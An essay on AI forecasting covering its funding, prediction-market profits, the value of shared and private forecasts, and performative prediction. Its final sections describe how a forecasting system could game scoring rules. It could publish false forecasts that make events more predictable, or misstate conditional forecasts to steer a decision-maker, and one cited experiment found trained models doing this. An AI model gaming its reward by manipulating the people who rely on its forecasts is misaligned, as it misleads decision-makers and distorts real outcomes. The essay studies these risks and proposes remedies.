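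The other half concerned sound reasoning. Researchers could propose tests of whether models are truthful, accurate about their own limits, and consistent when a question is reworded. Developers could propose tools such as a fact tracer, which would follow a claim back to its original source, or a program that would read an argument between two people and suggest bets they could make on their views.

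Coefficient Giving tried to predict what AI companies would neglect. It expected them to build broadly capable agents and to improve them largely on tasks that are easy to measure and worth a lot of money. A company has good reason to stop its model from inventing court cases, but much less reason to correct biases that customers never notice. Its incentives are worst on flattery, because users tend to like a model that mildly agrees with them. Coefficient Giving hoped that public, regularly updated tests of these faults would make companies compete to fix them.

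This argument is persuasive, but it counts against funding part of the forecasting half, about which Coefficient Giving was more confident. Accuracy is easy to score and some customers pay for it, so companies should supply it without help. They seem to have done so. The Cassi system that overtook the superforecasters on ForecastBench's market questions entered on 10 May 2026, when even a six-month project funded through the request would barely have begun. The argument applies less to tools that split up vague questions or explain forecasts, since no leaderboard measures how well they do this.

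### Smaller programmes

The Future of Life Foundation, which incubates new projects, has concentrated on tools for reasoning and coordination. Its *Fellowship on AI for Human Reasoning* offered participants $25,000 to $50,000 each to spend 12 weeks of 2025 on pilot projects. Sempere met Gordon Brander there and was greatly impressed by Deep Future, a scenario-planning app that Brander coded with AI assistants. The app asks users about a situation they want to explore and then analyses the forces at work in it, which is close to the "scenario planning on demand" that Forethought later described.

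In 2026 the Future of Life Foundation set aside about $200,000 for a competition on using AI to investigate difficult questions, with entries due on 19 July. It gave entrants three test cases:

- where COVID-19 came from, on which six Bayesian analyses of the same evidence differed by 23 orders of magnitude;
- whether the Large Hadron Collider could create a dangerous black hole, which is a settled question, so the task is to show what the reassuring answer depends on;
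- whether eggs are good for people, which is vague enough that deciding what to ask is much of the work.

The Foundation wants methods that record who made each claim, the evidence for it and the objections to it, so that the next investigator can build on the result. Prizes range from $5,000 to $50,000, and the Foundation estimated a 75% chance that a top-prize entry would also lead to an offer of further funded work. Judges have to decide whether an entry would help someone reason better, because it can't be given a Brier score. This is probably one reason companies have less incentive to build this kind of tool.

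Other donors have made smaller grants. FIRE, an American free-speech organisation, announced $1 million in cash and computing power for AI tools that support open inquiry. The Cosmos Institute reports in *AI x Truth-Seeking Grant Winners* that its programme has backed more than 100 projects, including Alexandria, an engine for testing claims. Aylin Caliskan will use an award from Schmidt Sciences to study whether language models reason towards conclusions they favour, as people often do (Tech Policy Lab, *Co-Director receives Schmidt Sciences award*, 2026). The Sloan Foundation (2026) lists a grant to the Brookings Institution to try AI-assisted ways for groups to solve complex problems.

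| Programme | Money | Purpose |
|---|---|---|
| Coefficient Giving's request | $8–10 million planned, later reduced | forecasting and sound reasoning |
| Future of Life Foundation fellowship | $25,000–$50,000 per person | pilot tools for reasoning and coordination |
| Future of Life Foundation competition | about $200,000 | methods for investigating hard questions |
| FIRE and Cosmos Institute | $1 million, usually $1,000–$10,000 each | prototypes built in 90 days |
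| Schmidt Sciences | $300,000 | research on motivated reasoning |
| Sloan Foundation | $100,000 | group problem-solving with AI |

Excluding the fellowship, the last four rows total $1.6 million, at most a fifth of what Coefficient Giving had planned to spend. They fall almost entirely under the reasoning half of its request. A $10,000 grant can fund a prototype, but not the two years of work someone would need to do to get a ministry to use it.

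### What companies supply

Several start-ups, including Cassi, Preseen, FutureSearch, Mantic and Lightning Rod, now compete to make accurate forecasts. Bridgewater, xAI and Google DeepMind have also built forecasting systems. When AI laboratories improve their general models, they also help every start-up that builds on those models.

Far more money has gone into prediction markets. *Forecasting is Way Overrated, and We Should Stop Funding It*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, reports that Kalshi and Polymarket have each raised billions of dollars and have monthly trading volumes in the tens of billions. Much of this trading is betting on basketball players' statistics, whether Bitcoin will rise in the next five minutes, and similar questions. Demand for such bets doesn't show that anyone will pay for forecasts on subjects such as arms treaties.

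### What they leave out

Independent measurement is the clearest gap in commercial supply. A company can publish its own benchmark, but customers have reason to be wary of the result. For example, FutureSearch's system ranks first on its own benchmark but lower in public contests.

Public contests are cheap. Metaculus offers bot makers $175,000 a year in prizes, nearly all of it through three $50,000 seasonal tournaments and a $1,000 contest every two weeks. It also has to pay staff and professional forecasters. Grants to Metaculus and the Forecasting Research Institute have probably influenced what companies build, because developers now tune their systems for these contests and advertise the results. University researchers have created other live benchmarks, such as Prophet Arena, so some public measurement would exist without these grants. But Prophet Arena has no panel of human forecasters,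 and recruiting one is expensive.

Markets also neglect questions about the distant future. Suppose an event has a 1% chance of happening in the next ten years, and a market prices it at 3%. A trader who knows better can buy "no" for 97 cents and expect to get 99 cents back ten years later. A savings account paying 4% would turn the same 97 cents into $1.44. If the exchange pays no interest, correcting the price is more profitable than saving only when

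(1 − p)/(1 − q) > (1 + r)ᵀ

where p is the true probability, q the market price, r the interest rate and T the number of years. In this case the price would have to be above 33%. A long-range market can therefore be badly wrong without giving anyone a reason to correct it.

Donors can pay forecasters directly instead, and AI has made that very cheap. FutureSearch's forecast about the common cold cost $8, and at that price $100,000 would buy 12,500 answers. Almost any organisation can afford $8, so subsidising individual answers now seems a poor use of grants. There is a shortage of well-chosen questions, reliable records of how they turned out, and evidence that the long-range answers are any good. Confidential forecasting is also in short supply. Decision-makers have told Josh Rosenberg, who runs the Forecasting Research Institute, that they particularly want to give a forecasting system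 their own private documents.

Free platforms are harder to judge. A commenter on the forum post from the Swift Centre, a forecasting consultancy, said it would be reasonable to spend a few hundred thousand dollars to keep Metaculus running as a public good. The commenter expects commercial markets to meet most of this need eventually, except on useful questions that attract too few traders to give a reliable price.

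### Have the grants changed decisions?

In the forum post, Marcus, once the top-ranked forecaster on the prediction market Manifold, argues that donors should stop funding forecasting. He estimates that effective altruists, who try to find the causes where money does the most good, have spent nearly $100 million on it. Other causes they support are credited with getting hundreds of millions of hens out of cages and saving about 200,000 lives from malaria. Marcus sees hardly any cases where a forecast demonstrably improved a decision, and he suspects that the funding continued because forecasting is an enjoyable game that became part of the movement's culture.

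The $100 million is a rough figure. Marcus took totals from Open Philanthropy's spreadsheets and agreed to correct the post after the Swift Centre said it had never received the millions the post attributed to it. Another commenter puts the Forecasting Fund's 2025 grants at $15.9 million.

Rosenberg replied that much of the evidence is confidential. He said his institute has informed AI companies' policies on handling more dangerous capabilities and advised senior US national security officials, but can't publish the details. In later comments on *Forecasting is Way Overrated, and We Should Stop Funding It*, he added that the institute shows case studies to its funders, who assess them. This secrecy may be unavoidable, but it leaves the funders best placed to judge their own grants.

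Rosenberg's most specific public example of a forecast influencing a decision comes from the 2022 Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament. Its forecasters expected AI systems to reach the top of most existing benchmarks within a few years, which helped persuade Open Philanthropy to invite proposals for better ones. The forecasters were right to expect rapid saturation. But Open Philanthropy was also one of the institute's funders, so the example provides little evidence about whether forecasts can influence a government. Rosenberg concedes that the impact has been "far from the dream I've long had for it".

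A forecast can change a decision without improving it. One commenter thinks forecasts of how hard it would be to produce cultured meat led animal-welfare donors to make better use of millions of dollars, but another doubts that the forecasts moved the donors in the right direction. Forecasts of when AI will reach human level have also affected many people's career choices, but nobody can yet tell how many of them chose well.

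Several defenders agree that donors spent too much on platforms and research. The commenter from the Swift Centre says the work of helping particular institutions use forecasts has been neglected, and reports advising a British minister's team on a central policy. That view fits the history of the US intelligence community's prediction market, which faced bureaucratic politics that a better platform would have done little to fix.

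A grant investigator at Founders Pledge, which advises donors, says that in their experience no important institution would respond differently to a forecast of 63% than to one of 65%, so paying for more precision is probably a waste. Founders Pledge recently made a grant to help a security think tank start its own forecasting practice. Most people the investigator consulted about that grant regarded the forecasts almost as a by-product. They valued having to ask precise questions, bring disagreements into the open and revise their views as events unfolded. If they are right, a cheap AI forecast will not provide the main benefit of forecasting unless the tool also makes its users do some of that work.

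Others, such as Eva Vivalt, see more value in numerical forecasts. Vivalt works on a platform that collects forecasts of social science experiments, and she uses them to decide how large an experiment needs to be. Marcus had suggested that asking three smart people would do as well as a prediction market. Vivalt replies that people know a few opinions are enough, and how to improve on them, because of research on forecasting. In her data, averaging several forecasts reduced the squared error by about 60%, and further adjustments brought the total reduction to 84%.

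Vivalt also believes that organisations with combined spending of more than $100 billion a year are interested in forecasts, though she expects most of them to do nothing substantial with the forecasts. Making that spending 0.016% more effective would be worth more than the fund's grants in 2025. Nobody has measured how much forecasts improve this spending, and Marcus distrusts arguments that multiply a tiny percentage by a huge number because people are very bad at estimating tiny percentages.

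Vivalt is planning a randomised trial of how forecasts affect decisions. Donors could also collect evidence from their own work. Coefficient Giving's staff already predict how their grants will turn out. They could record a provisional decision on each application, read an independent forecast, and then record their decision again. They could then publish only the share of decisions that changed and, later, how those grants performed, which would reveal nothing confidential about the applicants.

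## Who gains from better forecasts

A forecast can make its buyer millions without benefiting society. Suppose a new forecast raises the probability of a flood in Norhaven from 8% to 60% a week before the river peaks. If the council hears in time, it spends €10 million on barriers and avoids an average of €60 million in damage, so the forecast creates €50 million of value. If only a trader hears and sells shares in the city's main insurer, the buyers of those shares lose what the trader gains, and the city is no better protected.

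### Creating value and moving it

The economist Jack Hirshleifer worked out this difference in *The Private and Social Value of Information* (1971), using an imaginary economy that has only corn. Next year's harvest has a 60% chance of being good. Everyone will have 200 units if it is good and 80 if it is bad. People can trade claims that pay out only in a good year or only in a bad one. Each person can also invest one unit today to get 2.5 extra units next year, either only if the harvest is good or only if it is bad. Without a forecast, everyone invests for the bad year, when corn is scarcer.

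| Who knows what the harvest will be | Corn in a good year | Corn in a bad year |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 200 | 82.5 |
| Everybody | 202.5 | 82.5 |
| One person (that person's corn) | 337.5 | 202.5 |

If everybody learns that the harvest will be good, they all switch their investment and each get 2.5 more units. If only one person learns it, they can sell their claims on bad-year corn, which they know will be worthless, and buy good-year claims at the old prices. They gain 137.5 extra units, all at other people's expense. Averaged over good and bad years, a perfect forecast is worth 1.5 units to each person if everybody gets it, and 130.5 units to someone who gets it alone. In a town of 1,000 people, the public forecast creates 1,500 units in total, while the private one creates none.

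Hirshleifer concluded that people have too strong an incentive to pay for private foreknowledge. He also pointed out that a trader who has already bought the right claims gains by telling everyone, because the news moves prices in the trader's favour. Sharing the news creates some value if there is still time to change the planting. Prediction markets can work the same way, since anyone can read the price. If a trader's bets push the price of a contract on a Norhaven flood from 8 cents to 60, and the council sees this and learns of the risk a day earlier than it otherwise would have, the trader has helped the city.

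The conclusion also depends on the example's perfect markets, in which the informed person can profit by trading and has no reason to produce anything different. Most events have no such market. A shipping company that privately foresees a port strike will probably profit by sending its cargo elsewhere, which gets goods to people who need them even if the company never explains why.

### What AI traders have earned

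The largest claims of trading success come from the people who built the systems. The founder of Preseen told Scott Alexander of Astral Codex Ten that his AI had turned $35 into $2 million on the prediction market Kalshi in seven months. FutureSearch said it was beating the stock market by 25% with a market-neutral portfolio, built so that rises and falls in the whole market roughly cancel out. Alexander believes both companies, but his essay gives no trading records for either.

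Luck alone is a poor explanation for the Kalshi profit. At fair odds, the chance of turning $35 into $2 million is at most 35 in 2,000,000, or about 1 in 57,000, whatever the betting strategy. People who lost their $35 don't get written about, but tens of thousands of people would have to try before one such success became likely. Preseen's bot also beat all the human entrants in Market Pulse, a Metaculus contest about finance.

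Even if the account is accurate, it doesn't show what a large fund could earn. Alexander asked the founder whether he could multiply his money by the same factor again. The founder said he couldn't, because the easy money on Kalshi was limited, his AI had already taken it, and other people with similar AIs were starting to compete with him.

*Diversity, Efficiency, and Incentives in Political Prediction Markets* (2026) suggests that easy profits may be found in small, new markets. It calculated what a trader would have earned by betting on the forecasts of well-known statistical models during the 2024 US elections. None of the models would have made a profit on Kalshi's presidential markets, which drew more than $200 million. Trading on FiveThirtyEight's forecasts for individual House districts would have earned 58 cents per dollar staked, but those markets were six days old and had attracted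 less than a thousandth of the money in Kalshi's election contracts. Returns that high could make a hobbyist rich, but in markets that small the total profit would matter little to a bank.

General models have done badly when researchers gave them real money to trade. *Prediction Arena* (Zhang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) gave each of six leading models $10,000 to trade on Kalshi from 12 January to 9 March 2026, and each lost between 16.0% and 30.8%. The same models lost only 1.1% on average on Polymarket, where they traded for about half as long and could search the whole exchange for bets instead of choosing from a fixed list. The models had web search and a notebook but little other scaffolding, so their losses don't refute Preseen's claims about its own system. The losses do show that a leading model from early 2026 couldn't easily make money on prediction markets.

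The stock market looks no easier. *LLM Trading Agents Earn Beta, Not Alpha* (Wang, 2026) tested six small and mid-size models in 91 backtests covering a rising market, a falling one and a crash. It split each return into what the agent would have earned just by holding the market and common types of stock, and the remainder, called alpha. No run had a statistically significant alpha. Compared with buying or selling a random stock from the same sector on the same day, the agents' decisions ranked at the 54th percentile on average, where 50 means no skill.

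Wang also shows how easily a backtest can produce a false profit. A simple rule that traded on company news earned 0.32% per trade when the test matched headlines to prices by date. Many of those headlines had come out after the market closed, so the test let the rule trade on them before they were published. When trades could happen only after publication, the rule lost 0.07% per trade.

*Inside the Trading Loop* (Jia, Yu and colleagues, 2026) reports a better result. The system's practice account returned 34.5% between March and August 2026, while a fund tracking the S&P 500 returned 14.4%. But the system favoured stocks that had recently risen, the account had larger temporary losses than the fund, and it ran with fixed fallback rules, so the result reveals little about the language models' judgment. FutureSearch's claim needs the same scrutiny, because a market-neutral portfolio can still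 profit from leaning towards growth stocks or recent winners. The claim would be much easier to assess if FutureSearch published its alpha.

### Who loses

In the stock market, most investors can gain together when the economy grows. Prediction markets have no such source of gains, so one trader's winnings are other traders' losses (Levine, 2026, *The Robots Make the Predictions*).

Polymarket's public ledger shows roughly who profits. In *Most prediction market traders are losing money while bots rack up gains*, Silverman, Popper and Patino examined every account active since the beginning of 2025 for Bloomberg. Accounts that traded often enough to look automated made a combined profit of $131 million, and all other accounts together lost the same amount. Most of the profit went to 823 accounts that made more than $100,000 each, while most of the accounts that looked automated lost money.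 Across all accounts, more than 100,000 lost at least $1,000.

The evidence suggests that bots make money in prediction markets by getting better prices rather than by forecasting better. Quantpedia's *Who Profits from Prediction Markets?* summarises a study by Joshua Della Vedova. The study found that bots picked the right side 49.9% of the time and earned $133 million, while ordinary traders picked it 51.3% of the time and lost money. Bots traded earlier and got better prices. Someone who buys at 50 cents and is right 55% of the time gains an average of 5 cents per contract, while someone who waits until the price is 85 cents and is right 80% of the time loses 5 cents.

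In *Who Wins and Who Loses in Prediction Markets?*, Akey, Grégoire and colleagues (2026) analyze 588 million Polymarket trades and find that the top 1% of profitable users took 76.5% of the profits. Successful traders tended to be "makers", who post an offer and wait for someone to accept it, while unsuccessful traders tended to be "takers", who accept existing offers.

Takers also lose on Kalshi. The Roosevelt Institute's *Since Kalshi’s Launch, Ordinary Users Have Lost Half a Billion Dollars* (2026) estimates their losses at $583.5 million between July 2021 and May 2026, on more than $32 billion of trades. According to The American Prospect, another study found that takers lost an average of 1.12% per trade, but that they gained before professional firms began making offers on the platform.

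Some people profit from inside information. US prosecutors charged a soldier with using confidential information to make more than $400,000 by betting on the capture of Venezuela's president. The Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance's *From Iran to Taylor Swift* describes a user who bet heavily on Taylor Swift's engagement in the days before she announced it. But Akey and colleagues think insider trading is unlikely to explain the success of the largest winners.

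None of these studies measures what AI forecasters earn. A "bot" in the Polymarket data is any account that trades very often, and many bots may be simple programs without a language model. The ledger also doesn't show who owns an account. So there is good evidence that fast professional traders take money from the public, but only the developers' own reports suggest that AI forecasters profit in the same way through skill.

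Most of this trading also produces little information that people can use. About 64% of the takers' losses on Kalshi came from sports, and a better forecast of a basketball game helps hardly anyone prepare for anything. Hirshleifer made the same point with a horse race. If the race costs $100 to run and knowing the fastest horse is worth $5 to society, the race is not worth running for the information alone. Several owners may still pay for it together, because each expects to win money from the others.

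### Two rivals and one forecast

Forecasts can create much more value when they prevent a fight. Suppose two countries, Ardia and Belmark, both claim a piece of land that is worth 1 to each. The winner of a war would take all of it, and the war would do 0.1 of damage to each side.

Ardia's leaders think they have a 70% chance of winning a war, so they expect it to be worth 0.7 − 0.1 = 0.6. Belmark's leaders think their own chance is 60%, so they expect 0.5. Neither side would accept less than it expects from war, but these shares add up to 1.1 and there is only 1 to divide, so they can't settle.

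Now suppose both sides trust a forecasting system that gives Ardia a 55% chance and Belmark 45%. War is then worth 0.45 to Ardia and 0.35 to Belmark, or 0.8 in total. The remaining 0.2 is what they save by not fighting. If they divide it equally, Ardia gets 0.55 of the land and Belmark gets 0.45, and both do better than they would by going to war. In general, a settlement is possible if

p₁ + p₂ − 1 ≤ c₁ + c₂

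where p₁ and p₂ are the two sides' estimates of their own chances and c₁ and c₂ are their costs of fighting. The left side measures how far they are jointly overconfident. It was 0.3 before the forecast, and the costs add up to 0.2, so a forecast that removed only a third of the overconfidence would have been enough.

A private forecast can have a very different effect. Suppose Belmark's leaders underestimate their army and believe that Ardia has a 65% chance of winning. Ardia's leaders have a system that correctly estimates the chance at 55%, and they keep the estimate to themselves. They propose to divide the savings equally on Belmark's figures, which gives Ardia 0.65 of the land and Belmark 0.35. Belmark's leaders are pleased, since they expected only 0.25 from a war. In fact, a war would have been worth 0.35 to them, so they have gained nothing from the deal.

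| Situation | Ardia gets | Belmark gets | Ardia's gain over war | Belmark's gain over war |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both overconfident, so they fight | 0.45 | 0.35 | 0 | 0 |
| Both trust the 55/45 forecast | 0.55 | 0.45 | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| Only Ardia has it, and Belmark believes 65/35 | 0.65 | 0.35 | 0.20 | 0 |

Keeping a forecast secret isn't always the better choice. If Ardia's leaders learn the 55% figure while Belmark's still believe they have a 60% chance, Belmark will insist on at least 0.5. Ardia can then get 0.5 at most, so its leaders would rather show Belmark the forecast and settle for 0.55. Ardia's leaders therefore have a reason to publish forecasts that lower Belmark's expectations and to hide those that raise them. Belmark's leaders could treat silence as a hint that they are stronger than they think, but only if they know that Ardia has a forecasting system.

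The settlement also depends more on both sides trusting the same forecast than on the forecast being accurate. If both sides trusted a system that wrongly gave Ardia a 75% chance, they would still avoid war, but Belmark would get only 25% of the land, less than a war was actually worth to it. Whoever could bias the shared system could therefore take land without fighting. Forecasts also don't help if Belmark expects Ardia to break the agreement next year. Vaintrob and Cotton-Barratt propose other tools for that problem, such as AI arms inspectors that both sides could trust not to leak secrets.

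### Does access spread or concentrate power?

AI forecasting tools could spread power partly because they cost little. Hiring a team of superforecasters costs thousands of dollars and takes weeks, as Alexander notes, while FutureSearch's system answered his question about colds for $8. The small open model in *Do Your Own Research* was about as accurate as an older leading model on one test and costs 1.1 cents per question, so a village council could ask it 1,000 questions for $11. The researchers also released their training questions and software, so others can build on them. Public leaderboards, such as those of ForecastBench and Metaculus, help buyers choose a good system without trusting its seller.

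Forethought adds that the benefits could grow as more people use the tools. If many people could see similar analyses of a government's or company's motives, anyone would find it much harder to exploit what others don't know.

The opposing case is that people need more than a cheap forecast to gain from it. An AI company can use a new model for months before customers get it, and outsiders can't measure that advantage. Suppose the lead is six months, which is how far Alexander thinks general models are behind specialised forecasters. At Metaculus's rate of improvement of 0.9 points a month, when a public system gives 70% to what happens, a private one would give it about 74%. A council would rarely decide differently because of four percentage points. But a trader who could repeatedly pay 70 cents for something worth 74 would make more than 5% per trade on average, so a short lead matters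 most to people who can use it repeatedly.

Good data can cost far more than a forecast. While the Roosevelt Institute was studying Kalshi, the data company Dune withdrew public access to detailed records of Kalshi's trades and later offered them to customers for $40,000. Dune denies that the change was related to unfavourable news coverage of Kalshi that used the data. Forethought expects people with private information to keep a large advantage.

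Forethought also worries that if using more computing power on each question keeps improving forecasts, the rich could buy the best forecasts and use them to outmanoeuvre everyone else. The evidence so far is mildly reassuring. In Bridgewater's tests, extra runs soon helped less, and Zhang and colleagues found no relationship between how much research a model did and how much money it made, although they compared only six models. A large budget probably matters more for asking many questions than for answering one well.

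To benefit from a forecast, someone has to act on it. A hedge fund has staff who can trade within minutes, while a town may have one official who reads the forecast and needs a council vote to spend anything. Forethought expects governments, companies and other organisations to be the main users at first, with the public benefiting indirectly, for example through better journalism. Even large organisations can fail to use forecasts, as US intelligence agencies did when they ignored their own prediction market.

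The most serious worry is about small groups with bad intentions. Forethought warns that the tools could help people scheme, sometimes illegally, to benefit themselves while harming everyone else. Vaintrob and Cotton-Barratt similarly argue that some coordination tools could help a small clique gain and keep power. A president who wanted to stay in office illegally could ask a forecasting system which generals and judges would probably resist, and in which month the public would be least likely to protest. Journalists could ask the same system whether the president was planning a coup, but they wouldn't know what the president had said in private.

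On present evidence, access to accurate forecasts is spreading quickly, while profits from prediction markets are highly concentrated. Both can continue because the most successful traders seem to profit mainly from the timing and prices of their trades, which free forecasts for everyone would do little to change.

### Four remedies

**Public access** means letting everyone, or at least public bodies and charities, use a good system at little or no cost. This is already cheap and would have protected Belmark from underestimating its army. It does not address private data or the lack of staff, and two rivals who give the same system different secret documents will still get different answers.

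Published forecasts suit floods, epidemics and other events for which many people can prepare, because each town doesn't have to think of the question and pay for the answer itself. But Hirshleifer found a case where publication does harm. Suppose a river will flood one of two farms, with equal probability, and cause €100,000 of damage. The farmers can agree beforehand to share the loss, so that each pays €50,000. If someone announces which farm will flood before they sign, the lucky farmer has no reason to agree, and the other bears the full €100,000. Risk-averse farmers would pay to prevent such an announcement. The warning may still be worthwhile if it gives the unlucky farmer time to move livestock, and it doesn't harm the agreement if it comes after both have signed.

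**Shared forecasts between rivals** offer the largest gain in the bargaining example, but both sides have to trust the system. They could choose it together after its forecasts have been publicly scored for a few years, and agree on the wording of every question. Each side would still be tempted to supply misleading evidence. Vaintrob and Cotton-Barratt hope that AI could process both sides' secrets confidentially during a negotiation, which would remove one reason for withholding the truth. Agreement between rivals can also harm others. Two companies that share a demand forecast might use it to keep prices high, and Forethought has discussed on its podcast whether coordination tools are more likely to produce cooperation or collusion.

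**Disclosure of government use** would require a government to say which forecasting systems it has and what kinds of decisions it uses them for. Citizens and rival states still wouldn't see the forecasts, but they would know when the government's silence is suspicious. The detailed questions officials ask these systems can reveal military plans, so a government would probably have to publish them after a delay, though a legislature's auditors could see them sooner. Disclosure is the only one of the four that directly addresses misuse by people in office. It is also the easiest to evade, because an official can use a commercial system from a private account.

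For most public purposes, publishing forecasts looks like the best place to start, because it requires no agreement between rivals and helps most when people can prepare for what is forecast. It would do least to stop a group planning something in secret.

### Evidence that would decide between the two cases

The lead of private models over public ones is, in principle, the easiest thing to test. AI companies could let Metaculus run their unreleased models on the same questions as public systems and publish the scores a year later. Fears about secret foresight would look exaggerated if the private models were consistently only a point or two ahead, while a ten-point lead that lasted for years would support those fears. The test would depend on companies entering their best systems, so an independent evaluator would need the right to check that they had.

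Researchers could test the effect of wealth by running one system on several hundred questions with budgets of $1, $10, $100 and $1,000 per question. If accuracy stopped improving at $10, the rich would gain little by spending more on each forecast. If accuracy kept rising, Forethought's worry about computing power would be well founded.

Exchanges could require customers to label AI-controlled trading accounts, and could share the records with researchers. Akey and colleagues could then recalculate the share of profits going to the top 1% as AI tools become cheaper. A falling share and smaller losses per dollar for ordinary traders would suggest that the tools were spreading the gains. Della Vedova's method could also show whether the AI accounts made money by forecasting better or just by getting better prices.

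An experiment could test the bargaining example by having pairs of people negotiate over real money. Some pairs would get no forecast, some would share one, and in others only one person would see it. If the example is right, shared forecasts should produce more agreements and fairly equal gains, while private ones should leave the informed person with more. Repeating the experiment with a public record of who had access to a forecast would show whether disclosure is enough to protect the person without access.

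## When forecasts change what they predict

Publishing a forecast helps people prepare, but it can also change the event. If a newspaper forecasts that a bank will probably suffer a run, readers may withdraw their money and cause one, making the forecast self-fulfilling. If epidemiologists forecast a wave of infections and the government responds with social distancing, the wave may never come, making the forecast self-defeating. *Performative Prediction* (Hardt and Mendler-Dünner, 2023) treats both as examples of performativity, the influence of a prediction on the thing it predicts.

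The proof that honest forecasts get the best expected score assumes that the forecast does not affect the outcome. That assumption is safe for rainfall forecasts, but less safe for forecasts from an AI system that many banks, ministries and newspapers consult.

### Fixed points

Let p be the published probability of a bank run, and q(p) the true probability once people have read the forecast. Suppose that

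q(p) = 0.2 + 0.5p

Suppose a forecast of p produces a risk of q(p) = 0.2 + 0.5p. A forecast of 80% is too high, because it produces a risk of 60%, and a forecast of 10% is too low, because it produces a risk of 25%. A forecast is correct only at a fixed point, where q(p) = p. Solving p = 0.2 + 0.5p gives p = 0.4, so the only correct forecast is 40%.

A forecaster who keeps correcting the published figure, going from 80% to 60%, 50%, 45% and so on, gradually approaches 40%. Companies do something similar when they retrain a model on data that its own predictions have altered. Perdomo and colleagues introduced the term "performative prediction" in 2020 and worked out the conditions under which such retraining converges. They called the resulting predictions performatively stable.

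There can also be several fixed points. Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues (2023), in *Incentivizing honest performative predictions with proper scoring rules*, give a bank-run example with three:

q(p) = p − 1.5(p − 0.1)(p − 0.6)(p − 0.9)

Forecasts of 10%, 60% and 90% would each be correct here if published. The 60% forecast is unstable. A forecast of 61% raises the risk to slightly above 61%, and repeatedly correcting the forecast to match leads to 90%. Starting from 59% leads to 10%. An accurate forecaster can therefore choose whether the bank's risk of a run is 10% or 90%. Checking the forecaster's calibration would not reveal this choice, because the calibration would be perfect either way.

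### When a false forecast scores best

The expected Brier score is (p − q)² + q(1 − q). A forecaster who can influence the event can improve the score by lowering the last term, which means making the event more predictable, even if that makes the forecast less accurate. In the example with one fixed point, the expected score works out at 0.2 + 0.1p:

| Published forecast | True probability | Expected Brier score |
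|---|---|---|
| 0% | 20% | 0.20 |
| 40% | 40% | 0.24 |
| 100% | 70% | 0.30 |

The honest forecast of 40% scores worse than a false one of 0%. Under the log score, a forecast of 0% would receive an infinite penalty if the run happened, but the best-scoring forecast is still a false one of about 18%, which produces a risk of about 29%.

In the example with three fixed points, honest forecasts of 10% and 90% both have an expected Brier score of 0.09, so the score gives the forecaster no reason to prefer the forecast that makes a run less likely. The forecaster gets the best expected score, 0.054, by announcing that a run is certain, which makes it 94.6% likely.

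Oesterheld and colleagues prove that, under fairly mild assumptions about how forecasts affect events, the best-scoring forecast is almost never a fixed point unless it is 0% or 100%. For yes-or-no questions where the forecast has limited influence, a proper scoring rule can be designed to keep the error arbitrarily small. But the rule is impractical because it has to penalize the same small mistake far more heavily at some probabilities than at others. With three or more outcomes, no proper scoring rule can guarantee an arbitrarily small error.

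Stability doesn't guarantee a good score either. *Outside the Echo Chamber* (2021), a follow-up that Perdomo co-wrote, shows that stable predictions can be the worst available. *Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events* (2025) shows the same for predictions that are calibrated to the outcomes they help cause. If the first example is changed slightly to q(p) = 0.2 + 0.6p, a forecast of 50% has an expected score of 0.25, and every other forecast scores better. A reader would still want the 50% forecast, since it is the only correct one.

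So far, the evidence that AI forecasters might exploit their influence on events comes from proofs and toy experiments. A model trained on settled questions can't earn reward by changing the answers. Hudson (2024), in *Joint Scoring Rules*, suggests the problem could still arise if a system compares possible forecasts and chooses the one with the best expected score, or if competition selects for systems whose forecasts happen to influence events in their favour.

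How much a forecast changes the outcome also matters. *When Predictions Become News* describes an experiment in which researchers told some voters before a rerun election that the previous vote in their district had been decided by a single ballot. Turnout barely changed, so forecasts may have little effect on elections. Forecasts of bank runs are a greater concern, because depositors have good reason to act on what they expect other depositors to do.

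### Forecasts conditional on the response

Some events have no correct forecast. *Conditional Forecasts and Proper Scoring Rules for Reliable and Accurate Performative Predictions* (Boeken, Zoeter and Mooij, 2025) gives the example of officials who impose social distancing whenever the forecast probability of a large Covid outbreak is above 50%. In this example, distancing always prevents the outbreak, which is otherwise certain. A forecast above 50% is therefore wrong because it leads officials to prevent the outbreak, and a forecast of 50% or less is wrong because the outbreak then happens.

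Two conditional forecasts, 100% without distancing and 0% with it, solve this problem because both are correct whatever the officials decide. This works only if the forecast affects the outbreak solely through the officials' response. If frightened people also stay home by choice, the forecast of 100% without distancing may be wrong again. There must also be no hidden cause, like the full reservoir in Norhaven, that affects both the response and the outcome.

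Conditional forecasts also create a new reason to lie. Hudson repeats an example in which a decision-maker wants to choose the action more likely to succeed. Action A has a 50% chance of success and action B has 25%. If the forecaster reports both honestly, the decision-maker chooses A, and the forecaster's expected log score is −0.69. If the forecaster claims that A has only a 20% chance, the decision-maker chooses B, so nobody tests the claim about A. The forecaster's expected score improves to −0.56 because B's outcome is easier to predict.

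Hudson's remedy is to use at least two forecasters and score each relative to the others, as Metaculus does with its peer scores. Steering the decision-maker towards a predictable action then helps all forecasters equally, so it doesn't improve anyone's relative score. In a small experiment, training models with relative scores removed manipulative behaviour they had already learned. However, the main proof assumes that every forecaster knows the true probabilities. A forecaster who knows more than a rival could still gain by steering the decision-maker towards the action the rival understands least.

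Boeken and colleagues propose two other solutions. A decision-maker can pay the forecaster partly according to how well things turn out, but must then put a value on every possible outcome. Alternatively, the decision-maker can score only the gap between the forecast p and the true probability q, leaving out the q(1 − q) term. Nobody can observe that gap directly, but repeated cases can be used to estimate its square. If two similar towns receive the same forecast and their outcomes are independent, the product of their forecast errors averages (p − q)².

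### The same mistake in many places

Suppose ten banks each have a 5% chance of misjudging a coming crisis. If their errors are independent, the chance that at least five of them get it wrong is about 0.006%. If all ten rely on the same model, the chance is 5%. Each bank is equally accurate in both cases, so none would see the difference in its own record. Shared use also makes a forecast more influential. If all ten banks sell their assets after the same false warning, they could cause the crash they feared, whereas one bank selling alone may hardly affect prices.

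Using models from different companies reduces shared errors less than one might expect. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) studied 71 models that had answered the same multiple-choice exam questions. When two models were both wrong, they picked the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with 33% if they had chosen among the wrong answers at random. In a larger collection of 349 models, the figures were 42% and 13%. More accurate models had more similar errors, even when they came from different companies. Some of this agreement may come from faulty questions, since good models tend to agree when the official answer is wrong.

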